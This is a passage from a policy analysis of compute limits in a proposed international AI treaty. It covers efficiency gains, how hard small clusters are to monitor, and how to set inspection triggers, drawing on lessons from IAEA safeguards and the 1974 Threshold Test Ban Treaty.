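That makes 10^24 a high estimate without a stated probability. In the earlier example with a capability line of 10^27 FLOP, a limit of 10^24 left a 10% risk after two years, if the rates of progress in the two years were independent. MIRI hasn't named a capability line, so nobody can calculate the risk of its limit. Besides its gamble on 10^24, MIRI admits to gambling that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^22 FLOP, even after secret research that breaks the treaty.

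Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and leave them open to revision. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto. If a new method made 10^24 FLOP dangerous, either country could bring back the old limit by vetoing the change, and the country that had discovered the method might gain the most from doing so.

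### What a ban at 10^24 would cost

DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, slightly less than gpt-oss-120B. The draft would let people keep using both models but ban training new ones of that size, although neither was the most capable model available even in 2025. MIRI estimates that a training run at the limit costs around a million dollars, so the ban would affect start-ups and some universities as well as the largest companies. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would give up useful AI, that the United States would lose its lead and that inspections could leak secrets, but they think the alternative is worse.

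MIRI's proposal cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for limits below what the parties already have. The treaty forced the United States, Britain and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. It shows that states will sometimes accept such limits, but it is less helpful for choosing the number. Its negotiators knew roughly what a ship of a given size could do because their navies had built and sailed such ships, whereas MIRI's limit rests on a guess about models that nobody has trained.

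The draft also goes against Heim and Koessler's rule that the strictest requirements should have the highest threshold. The two positions differ on which mistake would be worse. Heim and Koessler worry about burdening developers whose models turn out to be harmless, a burden regulators can remove once tests show this. MIRI thinks that failing to restrict a single dangerous model could kill everyone. A government that shares this fear will find a limit of 10^24 reasonable, while one that doesn't will see it as a ban on hundreds of probably harmless models. Better data on efficiency would help both governments choose a number, but wouldn't settle that disagreement.

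The commenter on MIRI's post who cited SB 53 noted that politicians might compare 10^24 FLOP with the thresholds in existing laws, and warned that opponents could object that current regulations don't even treat such models as frontier models. The commenter suspected that lawmakers had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility and not on the basis of safety analysis. A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that a threshold meant to identify the leading developers naturally sits near the size of the largest training runs. The European threshold is therefore no evidence that a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is safe.

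### Two conditions for any limit

Barnett, who is also at MIRI, bases his analysis on this draft. His two conditions for a training limit are that advanced models need large, monitored clusters and that models trained below the limit are harmless. He asks what could make either condition fail.

A developer could undermine the first condition by spreading one training run over many small clusters, each too small for inspectors to watch. Scher and colleagues would therefore also require any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Chips joined by fast connections count as one group. Barnett suggests that governments could lower the size limit if methods for distributed training improve, or ask internet providers to look for traffic from such training.

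Better methods put both conditions at risk. Sixteen H100s running at half speed on low-precision numbers need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Suppose that 10^24 FLOP is just enough to train a dangerous model with the methods available when the treaty begins, and that methods keep improving despite the draft's restrictions on research. The table shows how long an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips would need to train such a model if the yearly gain is at the low end of Barnett's range, at Ho's best guess, or at the high end of Barnett's range.

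| Gain in efficiency per year | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 730 days | 243 days | 81 days |
| 10× | 730 days | 73 days | 7 days |
| 60× | 730 days | 12 days | 5 hours |

If methods improve 10× a year, a dangerous run would need only 10^22 FLOP after two years. The developer wouldn't have to report it, and MIRI's second gamble would have failed. Governments could keep the time needed for a dangerous run at two years by lowering the permitted cluster size as methods improve, but after one year they would have to track anyone who owned two H100s.

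Inference compute also threatens the second condition, because it can make up for some of the training that a limit forbids. Forethought thinks this substitution has limits, since a model at GPT-4's level might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much inference compute. But regulators can't easily add inference to a training limit, because the total would then depend on how each user runs the model.

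A limit may even speed up the improvements that undermine it. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a commentary on regulation from Hyperdimensional, argues that thresholds give developers one more reason to find methods that use less compute. This effect is probably small under existing laws, since compute is expensive and developers already want to save it. Under a ban the incentive would be much stronger, because better methods would be the only legal way to train a more capable model.

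### Smaller limits are harder to monitor

Lowering the limit gives more protection against unknown efficiency gains, but it also makes the declared figures harder to check. MIRI notes that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000. A suspicious government can concentrate on the world's largest data centres if the limit is 10^26, but at 10^24 it also has to consider much smaller sites. Most of these will belong to companies and universities doing nothing wrong, but their owners would still have to declare their chips and accept inspections.

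Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: watching known chips, tracking new ones as they leave the factory, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Lower limits make the first two more expensive but still possible, because inspectors know where to look and only a few companies can make advanced chips. The search for undeclared chips fails first, because a small data centre looks much like any other commercial building, while a very large one can be recognised by its power use and cooling equipment. A smaller site also leaves fewer records and employs fewer people who might report it.

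The estimate of where detection fails rests on a single study based on open sources, as its authors acknowledge. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and a government that deliberately hides a site may be able to conceal a larger one. Finding hidden sites is also easier if the tracking of new chips works, because governments then need to search only for chips that existed before the treaty. Even so, Scher and colleagues expect clusters just above 16 H100s to be difficult to find, and MIRI says such clusters probably can't be monitored reliably.

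Cutting the limit from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would better protect a state against a rival with unexpectedly good methods, but the state would have less reason to believe that the rival had declared every run. Below some point, a further cut adds more risk from hidden runs than it removes by guarding against better methods. Nobody has estimated where that point is. It depends on how well intelligence agencies can find small sites, and they keep that ability secret.

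The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. MIRI gives detection little weight in choosing its compute limit, although it agrees that detection is a reason for a higher one. One of its readers thinks detection should be central, and believes that 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough to train a superintelligence. The reader concludes that governments need a plan that doesn't depend on enforcing a limit that low, since nobody could enforce it.

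## False alarms and missed violations

An agreement that limits declared compute also needs a trigger, a declared value near the limit at which the parties must respond, for example with an inspection. Because a declaration doesn't reveal effective compute, a rival below the capability line can reach the trigger, which is a false alarm, and a rival above the line can stay under the trigger, which is a missed violation. "Violation" here means only that the rival crossed the capability line, which it can do while declaring every operation truthfully.

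### A declaration of 3 × 10^25 FLOP

In the running example, the line is 10^27 FLOP and the yearly gain has a median of 10× and an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Suppose the rival declares 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It is over the line if its methods improved more than 33-fold, which has a probability of about 17%.

The central estimate of effective compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, well below the threshold, so a trigger based on it does not fire and is wrong 17% of the time. The high estimate, which has a 10% chance of being exceeded, is 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, so a trigger based on it fires and is wrong 83% of the time. Two states that agree completely about the evidence could therefore reach opposite decisions by using different triggers.

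Suppose twenty rivals each declare 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the same year. On average, 3.4 of them are over the line and 16.6 are not. The central-estimate trigger misses all 3.4, while the lower trigger catches them but also raises 16.6 false alarms. Because the declarations are identical, any trigger based on them alone must flag all twenty rivals or none.

The number of rivals over the line in any given year could be very different from the average. If the rivals' gains are independent, there is only about a 2.5% chance that none of the twenty is over the line. If they all improve at the same unknown rate, there is an 83% chance that none is over and a 17% chance that all are.

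### Trading one error for the other

When declarations differ in size, the parties can choose how many false alarms and how many missed violations to accept. Suppose twenty rivals declare their compute, five at each of 3 × 10^24, 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Their chances of being over the line are about 0.3%, 3%, 17% and 50%, so on average 3.5 of the twenty are over it.

| Trigger (FLOP) | Alarms | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed violations |
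|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 (central estimate) | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 × 10^25 (10% high estimate) | 10 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| 5 × 10^24 (1% high estimate) | 15 | 3.5 | 11.5 | 0.01 |
| Alarm for every declaration | 20 | 3.5 | 16.5 | 0 |

Lowering the trigger from 10^26 to 2 × 10^25 adds about five false alarms for each additional violation it catches. Lowering it again to 5 × 10^24 adds about 29 for each additional violation, and raising an alarm on every declaration adds about 380.

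Arms control specialists met the same trade-off in the 1980s, when American officials were demanding verification that left no doubt about Soviet compliance. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) describes it with an "identification curve", which plots the chance that a violator sets off an alarm against the chance that an innocent party does. In the example above, the central-estimate trigger catches 71% of violators and wrongly accuses 15% of the innocent, while the 10% trigger catches 95% and wrongly accuses 40%. Changing the trigger only moves a government along the curve, so it needs better evidence to catch more violators without accusing more of the innocent.

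O'Neill criticises officials for judging verification only by the chance of detecting a violation. In 1979 the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, described a scale on which "high confidence" meant a 90% to 100% chance of detection. Any government can reach 100% by accusing the other side whatever the evidence, but no treaty would survive the false accusations.

### What an alarm means

The meaning of an alarm depends on how many rivals were over the line to begin with. O'Neill gives the standard rule from probability theory, which is easiest to use with odds:

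odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the rival is over the line / chance of it if the rival is not)

Suppose an intelligence agency also assesses each rival. It flags 80% of those over the line and 10% of those below it, so a flag multiplies by 8 the odds that a rival is over the line.

| Declared compute (FLOP) | Chance of being over the line | Chance after a flag |
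|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | 0.3% | 2% |
| 10^25 | 3% | 22% |
| 3 × 10^25 | 17% | 62% |
| 10^26 | 50% | 89% |

The agency is equally accurate in every row, but a flag on the smallest run is wrong 98% of the time, while a flag on the largest is wrong only 11% of the time. Searches for rare threats all have this problem. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* cites Schneier's rough calculation that mass screening would raise tens of millions of false alarms for each real terrorist plot it uncovered.

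The starting odds are also partly a matter of opinion. Two analysts can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same declaration if one believes the rival has excellent secret methods and the other thinks it is behind.

Rivals may also react to monitoring, which changes how likely they are to be cheating before any flag is raised. O'Neill shows this with a game in which one state decides whether to cheat and the other decides whether to accuse. With a poor test, which flags 30% of cheaters and 20% of honest states, the first state cheats 53% of the time, and a flag means a 63% chance of cheating. With a better test, which flags 76% of cheaters and 10% of honest states, it cheats only 12% of the time, and a flag means a 50% chance. A flag from the better test is less likely to be correct because the test deters most cheating. The payoffs are invented, but the example is a good reason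 not to judge a trigger only by the share of its alarms that are false.

Deterrence is weaker if a rival can have a lead without noticing it, as OpenAI may have done with its reasoning methods.

### How nuclear inspectors handle the two errors

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether countries have diverted nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. Its inspectors compare the amount that should be in a plant with the amount measured there. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", is rarely zero even when nothing has been diverted, because measurements are imperfect. The inspectors raise an alarm only if the difference is too large for measurement error to explain.

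The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines both errors and gives 1% as a typical false alarm probability, which is the chance that an honest plant sets off an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. The IAEA keeps this figure low to limit the number of discrepancies it has to investigate. The comparable figures in the twenty-declaration example are 15% for the central-estimate trigger and 40% for the 10% trigger.

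Keeping false alarms rare makes the IAEA more likely to miss diversions at large plants. Cochran (2005) writes in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the unexplained difference between recorded and measured plutonium is around 0.5% to 1% of the plutonium that passes through. For a pilot plant handling 80 tonnes of fuel a year, this is about 4 to 8 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. If Cochran's figure is roughly the standard deviation of the measurement error, a test with a 1% false alarm probability has a 9% to 37% chance of detecting that 8 kilograms are missing. At a commercial plant ten times as large, the chance is below 2%, barely above the false alarm rate.

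The IAEA can accept such a weak test because it also uses seals, cameras and unannounced inspections. A state that has only declarations would miss most violations if it used the same 1% figure.

The IAEA's distinction between random and systematic error also applies here. Repeated measurements reduce random error but not systematic error, such as the error from a badly calibrated scale. An outsider's mistake about a rival's methods is mostly systematic.

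In 1977 an IAEA advisory group set numerical goals for how much missing material matters, how quickly inspectors should notice it, how likely they should be to notice it, and how often they may raise a false alarm. Cochran points out that the group offered these as provisional planning guidelines, not requirements. He also says that limited resources and resistance from member countries made inspections less frequent than the goals implied.

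### What each error costs

A false alarm does the least harm when it leads only to a needless inspection, which takes time and may expose trade secrets. It does much more harm if a government treats it as proof of a violation. That government may leave the treaty or start larger training runs of its own, which then set off the rival's trigger.

Alarms also help people who want a treaty to fail. O'Neill describes a 1987 report in which the Reagan administration listed twelve actual or likely Soviet violations of arms agreements. The Arms Control Association, which supported the agreements, disputed most of these claims. Six of the disputes were about facts, including the size of underground nuclear tests. O'Neill says that opponents of arms control sometimes made accusations to weaken the treaties. A low compute trigger would give such opponents new accusations to make every year.

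People also learn to ignore a system that repeatedly raises false alarms. If five rivals a year declare 10^25 FLOP and the trigger is 5 × 10^24, every declaration sets off an alarm, but the parties can expect only one real violation every six years. Officials would handle about 29 false alarms for each real one, and would probably not be paying much attention when it came.

A missed violation may be impossible to undo, because a rival can copy a finished model to other sites or use it to speed up its own research before anyone learns what it can do. But of the rivals over the line after declaring 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about four in five are over it by less than a factor of 3.3. According to O'Neill, the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations wanted verification good enough to allow a timely response to militarily significant cheating, a standard that tolerates small violations. Allan Krass's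 book on verification also considers how much evasion would matter militarily, given that total certainty is impossible. If harm rises steeply with distance over the line, a government should give more weight to the rare large violations than to the common small ones.

### From costs to a trigger

Let p be the chance that the rival is over the line, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed violation. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × M, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. An alarm is therefore worthwhile when

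p > F / (F + M) = 1 / (1 + R)

where R = M / F, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed violation. In the running example, each value of R gives a trigger.

| R | Alarm if p is above | Trigger (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10^26 |
| 5 | 17% | 3 × 10^25 |
| 9 | 10% | 2 × 10^25 |
| 99 | 1% | 5 × 10^24 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 2 × 10^24 |

A state that uses the central estimate implicitly treats a false alarm and a missed violation as equally bad, while one that uses the 10% high estimate treats a missed violation as nine times as bad. For a declaration of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the break-even value of R is about 4.9, so a state with a higher R can be right to raise an alarm even if it thinks the rival is probably innocent.

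If one state thinks R is 9 and another thinks it is 99, their triggers differ by a factor of almost four, even if they agree on every fact. For a very large R, the trigger also depends on the assumed shape of the tail. With the heavy-tailed distribution considered earlier, an R of 999 gives a trigger of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the table.

M includes only the harm that an alarm could prevent. O'Neill's version of the rule makes this explicit by comparing the value of accusing a violator with the value of not accusing it. If the alarm comes too late to change anything, the two values are nearly equal and M is close to zero, however serious the violation. Cochran thinks nuclear safeguards have this weakness. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state needs only 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts, and its goal was to detect a diversion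 of such material within a month. Cochran argues that either period is too short for diplomatic pressure to work. For the same reason, a declaration made before a training run is much more useful than one made after it, when the model already exists.

### Graded responses

The formula assumes that every alarm leads to the same response and every false alarm does the same harm, but a treaty can require a mild response at first and a harsher one only if suspicion grows. Each response is then triggered by a different level of suspicion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a missed violation does 1,000 units of harm, needless questions do 1, a needless inspection does 50 and an undeserved sanction does 1,000.

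| Response | Justified if p is above | Declared compute that reaches it (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.1% | 2 × 10^24 |
| Inspection | 5% | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Sanction | 50% | 10^26 |

These thresholds are somewhat too low for the milder responses, because questions don't stop a violation unless they lead to a stronger response. A rival that declares 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have to answer questions and admit inspectors, but would face no penalty unless the inspectors found something.

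*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar escalating series of responses to ambiguous findings. The first is to request clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those that some arms treaties set up. A focused investigation of particular sites or staff comes next, followed by more intrusive checks, such as letting more people inspect the rival's records. In extreme cases, the other side could demand that the rival switch off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation. This would show that those centres weren't being used for a violation, but at a high economic cost. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, so that a rival can't get away with a series of ambiguous actions that add up to a serious violation.

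Under IAEA agreements, the agency can carry out a special inspection with wider access if information from the state and from routine inspections isn't adequate, but it has to consult the state first.

Graded responses do better than any single trigger because each step collects new evidence. In the earlier example of twenty declarations of four different sizes, setting the trigger for an investigation at 5 × 10^24 FLOP means investigating fifteen rivals, of whom 3.5 are violators on average. If investigations confirm 90% of real violations and wrongly find violations by 5% of innocent rivals, the parties sanction about 3.2 violators and 0.6 innocent rivals, and miss 0.4 violations. If they instead sanctioned everyone who declared 10^26 FLOP, without investigating, they would sanction 2.5 violators and 2.5 innocent rivals, and miss one violation. Investigating reduces both errors, which changing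 the trigger alone could not do.

In O'Neill's nuclear example, a network of seismic stations can't always tell an explosion from an earthquake. If inspectors are allowed to drill for radioactivity wherever the network detects a suspicious event, false alarms almost disappear.

Inspections may be scarce, though. In the early 1960s, negotiations over a nuclear test ban stalled partly because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. An inspector with a quota has to decide whether to investigate a suspicious event now or save the inspection for later. With ten inspections for the twenty declarations, the parties could check the two largest sizes, which contain 95% of the violations on average. With five, they could check only the largest size, which contains 71%.

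Inspections are also more intrusive for compute than for seismic events. A rock sample reveals little except whether a bomb went off, but an inspector measuring a rival's efficiency has to look at the methods the rival most wants to hide. Baker and colleagues propose that compliance tests report only a yes or no where possible, with more released only if suspicion remains. If the rival expects the investigation to leak its methods, the loss from a needless inspection is far greater than the 50 units in the table, and the trigger for inspecting has to rise.

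### What the trigger rewards

Negotiators also have to consider what rivals will do once they know the trigger. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that leads the inspected party to obey the rules even if it would like to break them.

Among honest rivals, those with poor methods are the most likely to set off a trigger on declared compute. Suppose the trigger is 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the line for effective compute is 10^27. A rival whose methods haven't improved at all declares 3 × 10^25 and sets off the trigger, although its effective compute is 33 times below the line. Another rival, with a 60-fold gain, declares 1.9 × 10^25 and doesn't set it off, although its effective compute is 1.1 × 10^27. The second rival knows its own efficiency and can keep its run just below the trigger, so declarations in that range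 may hide more violations than the bell curve predicts.

An inefficient rival can gain a lot by disclosing how little its methods have improved. If it convinces the others that the improvement was no more than threefold, it could train with up to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 17 times the trigger, without crossing the line. A rival with a 60-fold gain would only hurt itself by revealing it. If every rival with a gain below the median of 10× came forward, the chance that a silent rival declaring 3 × 10^25 FLOP was over the line would double, from 17% to 34%. Silence would then be evidence of a larger gain, which would give the least efficient of the remaining rivals a reason to come forward too.

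A central-estimate trigger gives the rival in the example no reason to explain itself, because a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP causes no alarm either way. A cautious trigger penalizes secrecy, but it is fair to inefficient rivals only if they can prove how inefficient they are.

The response must also be believable. A government that decides case by case may not want to risk a treaty over a rival that is 83% likely to be innocent, and a rival that expects this hesitation has less to fear. O'Neill notes that game theorists found advantages in an inspector publicly committing to a rule in advance. But he doubts that a sensible government would carry out a threat once doing so would harm it, unless something forced it to. A treaty can partly force a response by making the first steps automatic, so that a declaration above the trigger leads to questions and an inspection without anyone accusing the rival.

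## A limit policed by estimate: the Threshold Test Ban Treaty

From 1976 to 1990, the United States had to rely on estimates to judge whether the Soviet Union was complying with a limit on nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 3 July 1974, barred both countries from testing nuclear weapons with yields above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. American scientists had no access to the Soviet test sites, so they inferred each yield from the shaking that seismic stations recorded thousands of kilometres away. The conversion from shaking to yield depended on the rock under the test site, and Americans argued for more than a decade about how much to correct for it.

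The 150-kiloton limit had little to do with how well anyone could measure a test's yield. One of the negotiators recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that the delegation left the limit to the two leaders and that he expected 100, 200 or 300 kilotons. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, raised the offer to 150 after learning overnight that the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 was chosen because it interfered least with the American weapons programme. The limit took effect only in the spring of 1976, which gave both sides almost two years to test larger warheads first.

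### From magnitude to yield

An underground explosion sends out compression waves, known as P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth. Seismologists measure their size at many stations, correct for distance and express the result as a magnitude, which is a logarithm. Magnitude rises with yield:

m = a + b × log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants fitted to explosions of known yield. The US government kept its own constants secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give a formula for large explosions in hard rock at the Nevada test site:

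log₁₀ Y = 1.25 × m − 4.95

Rearranging it gives a = 3.96 and b = 0.8, so an explosion of 150 kilotons in Nevada has a magnitude of about 5.70. Since b is below 1, an error in the magnitude grows on the way to the yield. If the magnitude is too high by δ, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of

10^(δ/b) = 10^(1.25 × δ)

An error of 0.3 therefore multiplies the yield by 2.4, and an error of 0.45 multiplies it by 3.7.

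Errors of this size arose because Nevada and eastern Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out most of its tests, lie on different rock. Nevada is geologically young, and the mantle beneath it is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The rock under the Kazakh site is old and cold and transmits them well. A bomb exploded there therefore produces a larger signal than the same bomb in Nevada, and the Nevada formula overstates its yield. Seismologists call the difference in magnitude the bias and subtract it before converting magnitude to yield.

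The largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2, and their estimated yields depend heavily on the assumed bias.

| Bias subtracted | Estimated yield at magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons |

American officials had seen the effect long before the treaty. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb, code-named LONGSHOT, under an Alaskan island where the rock also transmits P waves well. The Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons. With b at 0.8, that overestimate corresponds to a bias of 0.46.

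### Estimating the bias from outside

Nobody outside the Soviet Union knew the yield of a Kazakh test, so seismologists looked for signals that the hot mantle under Nevada didn't distort. Surface waves largely avoid the hot mantle because they travel along the outside of the Earth. Evernden and Marsh calculated the yields of 33 Soviet explosions twice, once from surface waves and once from P waves with the uncorrected Nevada formula. The P-wave yields came out three to four times as large. Subtracting 0.2 from the P-wave magnitudes was not enough to make the two sets agree. Subtracting 0.35 worked for Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet Union's Arctic test site, and 0.45 worked better for the Kazakh site. P-wave arrival times, which also depend on the mantle's temperature, gave a bias of 0.45 for the Kazakh site as well.

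Estimates from surface waves can also be wrong, because an explosion can release stress already stored in the surrounding rock, as a small earthquake would, and so change the waves. Evernden and Marsh saw no sign that this had distorted the readings for the large Kazakh tests.

Evidence from outside seismology pointed the same way. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union deployed missiles whose warheads the CIA estimated at 300 to 600 kilotons. Five tests at Novaya Zemlya before the limit took effect had almost the same magnitude. With a bias of 0.2, their estimated yields are 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known Soviet warhead. With a bias of 0.35, they are 400 to 500 kilotons, within the CIA's range. The comparison holds only if the Soviet Union tested the warheads at full yield and the CIA's estimates were right.

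Even seismologists who agreed that the bias was large disagreed on the yields. Lynn Sykes and his colleagues used a bias of 0.35 and got an average of about 150 kilotons for the six largest Kazakh tests from 1976 to 1986. Evernden and Marsh used 0.45, which should give lower yields, but got about 175 for the largest tests, so the two groups must also have used different magnitudes or constants. Evernden and Marsh did not regard 175 as proof of cheating. They expected the excess to disappear with a better understanding of the seismology, but they had not shown that it would.

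### The charge of "likely" violations

Once the limit took effect, the Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began to report Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the yield estimates needed a bias correction. Van der Vink and Paine say the panel chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh put the chosen correction at 0.2.

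In this report's terms, the panel had chosen a high estimate. If the true bias was 0.45, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have been estimated at about 310 kilotons.

Critics on the other side thought that any correction was too generous. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, accused the Carter administration of introducing the correction to avoid a confrontation. Tests that had appeared to be around 300 kilotons, a violation, were now within the limit. The suspicion is understandable, since the correction came when it was politically convenient. But the physical effect was real, as LONGSHOT had shown twelve years earlier, and the surface waves suggest that the panel corrected too little.

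From 1984, President Reagan's reports to Congress called a number of Soviet tests a "likely violation" of the treaty. The charge rested partly on the tests' high magnitudes and partly on an increase over time. The largest magnitudes in Kazakhstan rose from about 5.8 in the first two years to 6.2 later. The bias is the same for both periods, so the yields rose about 3.2-fold whatever its value. If the early tests were already at the limit, the later ones were about 475 kilotons. If the bias was 0.45, the early tests were only about 55 kilotons and the later ones about 173. The rise may simply reflect the Soviet Union moving its larger tests from the Arctic to Kazakhstan.

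The most persuasive evidence against the charge came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and had no interest in clearing the Soviet Union. Its head of treaty verification told the Senate in 1987 that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. The administration did not withdraw the charge. In 1988 William Burns, director of the arms control agency, told Congress that violations were likely because the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, which treated the inability to verify compliance as evidence of violations. The Bush administration's first report, in February 1990, said only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit.

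Van der Vink and Paine believe that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete ban on nuclear testing. They quote a former Pentagon official who said colleagues with that aim saw the limitations of the government's preferred measuring method as virtues. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was helping to monitor Soviet tests, so the two were hardly neutral.

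### What a factor of two meant

The main independent review was *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), which van der Vink directed at the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's technical advisory office. The government described its seismic estimates as accurate to "a factor of two", meaning that the true yield had a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. A Pentagon witness told the Senate in 1987 that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 or less.

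The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that two such tests had a 1 in 1,600 chance of both passing, and three had a 1 in 64,000 chance. Multiplying the odds works only if the errors are independent. The office attributed most of the uncertainty to the bias, and a wrong estimate of the bias shifts every reading from a site in the same direction. If all the uncertainty were of that kind, three tests would still have a 1 in 40 chance of passing. But to exploit this, a cheat would have had to know that the Americans were subtracting too much, and they had deliberately subtracted little.

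Tests that complied with the treaty could also produce readings above the limit. If the Soviet Union tested twenty bombs at exactly 150 kilotons, there was a 92% chance that at least one would read 225 or more. The office therefore recommended judging the whole pattern of tests. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit if analysts used a low bias, and about as many American tests did when measured the same way. The office suggested that a reading would have to reach about 180 to 190 kilotons before anyone could conclude that a violation was likely.

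Because a bomb can explode with more force than its designers predict, the two governments also agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations. Van der Vink and Paine call this the "whoops" clause. It meant that a government could pass off an occasional deliberate test slightly above the limit as an accident.

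In 1974, American officials accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty in estimates of a test's yield. By the late 1980s, the government wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy it claimed for its own new method.

| Method | Factor of uncertainty (95%) |
|---|---|
| P waves recorded outside the Soviet Union, official figure | 2 |
| Several kinds of seismic wave combined, site not calibrated | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Several kinds of seismic wave combined, site calibrated | 1.3 |
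| CORRTEX, the new on-site method, as claimed for tests above 50 kilotons | 1.3 |
| Chemical analysis of radioactive debris | 1.1 |

Combining several kinds of seismic wave reduces the random errors but not the bias. Reliably removing the bias would require calibration with an explosion of known yield at the same site.

### The missing calibration

The treaty's original protocol called for each side, after ratification, to test only at declared sites and to give the other the yields of two past tests in every geologically distinct testing area, so that the other could calibrate its estimates. But the Senate held off ratifying, partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields, so the two sides did not exchange the data that would have improved the measurements. Even an exchange would have left some doubt, because the protocol gave neither side a way to check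 the yields it received.

In 1988 the two countries arranged joint experiments at each other's test sites to solve this problem. The Americans brought CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. This measurement doesn't rely on the host's word, but an error of one metre in the distance between cable and bomb can change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

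The first results, from the Nevada test, were awkward for the Americans. Press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine put the CORRTEX reading at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have made the American explosion a violation. The State Department said the test had complied. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that distant Soviet seismic stations, the kind of equipment American officials had dismissed, had measured 140 kilotons. All these readings are consistent with a legal test measured with a 30% error.

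The US government refused to publish the yield of the matching Soviet test, although the Soviet Union had reportedly agreed to its publication. A Soviet journal did publish the yields of many earlier explosions, and a seismic station in Norway had recorded a suitable wave from four of the more recent ones. All four measurements agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. This is encouraging, but there were only four explosions, and the published yields were the Soviet Union's own figures.

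The joint experiments helped the two sides agree on a new protocol with on-site measurement and data exchanges. It also provided for seismic monitoring of every test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017). The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) records that the Soviet Union declared two official test sites, the Kazakh one and Novaya Zemlya, when it ratified the treaty. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990 and ratification followed on 11 December, so the improved system never measured a Soviet test under the ratified treaty.

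### Rock and algorithms

To work out a rival's effective compute from its declared compute, a state has to supply its own estimate of the rival's algorithmic efficiency, just as a state working out a nuclear test's yield from its seismic magnitude had to supply its own estimate of the effect of the rock.

Soviet rock made explosions look larger than they were, so Americans who ignored it raised false alarms. Secret methods, by contrast, make a rival's model look weaker than it is, so an outsider who ignores them misses violations. The cautious choice for the Air Force panel was to correct too little for the rock, but with AI it is to overcorrect for secret methods.

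The uncertainty about AI is also much larger. Ho's interval for one year of efficiency progress, converted to the same 95% level, is a factor of about 12 either way, compared with a factor of two for Soviet yields. The two governments could not resolve an uncertainty of a factor of two for fourteen years, so a factor of 12 would probably be harder to resolve.

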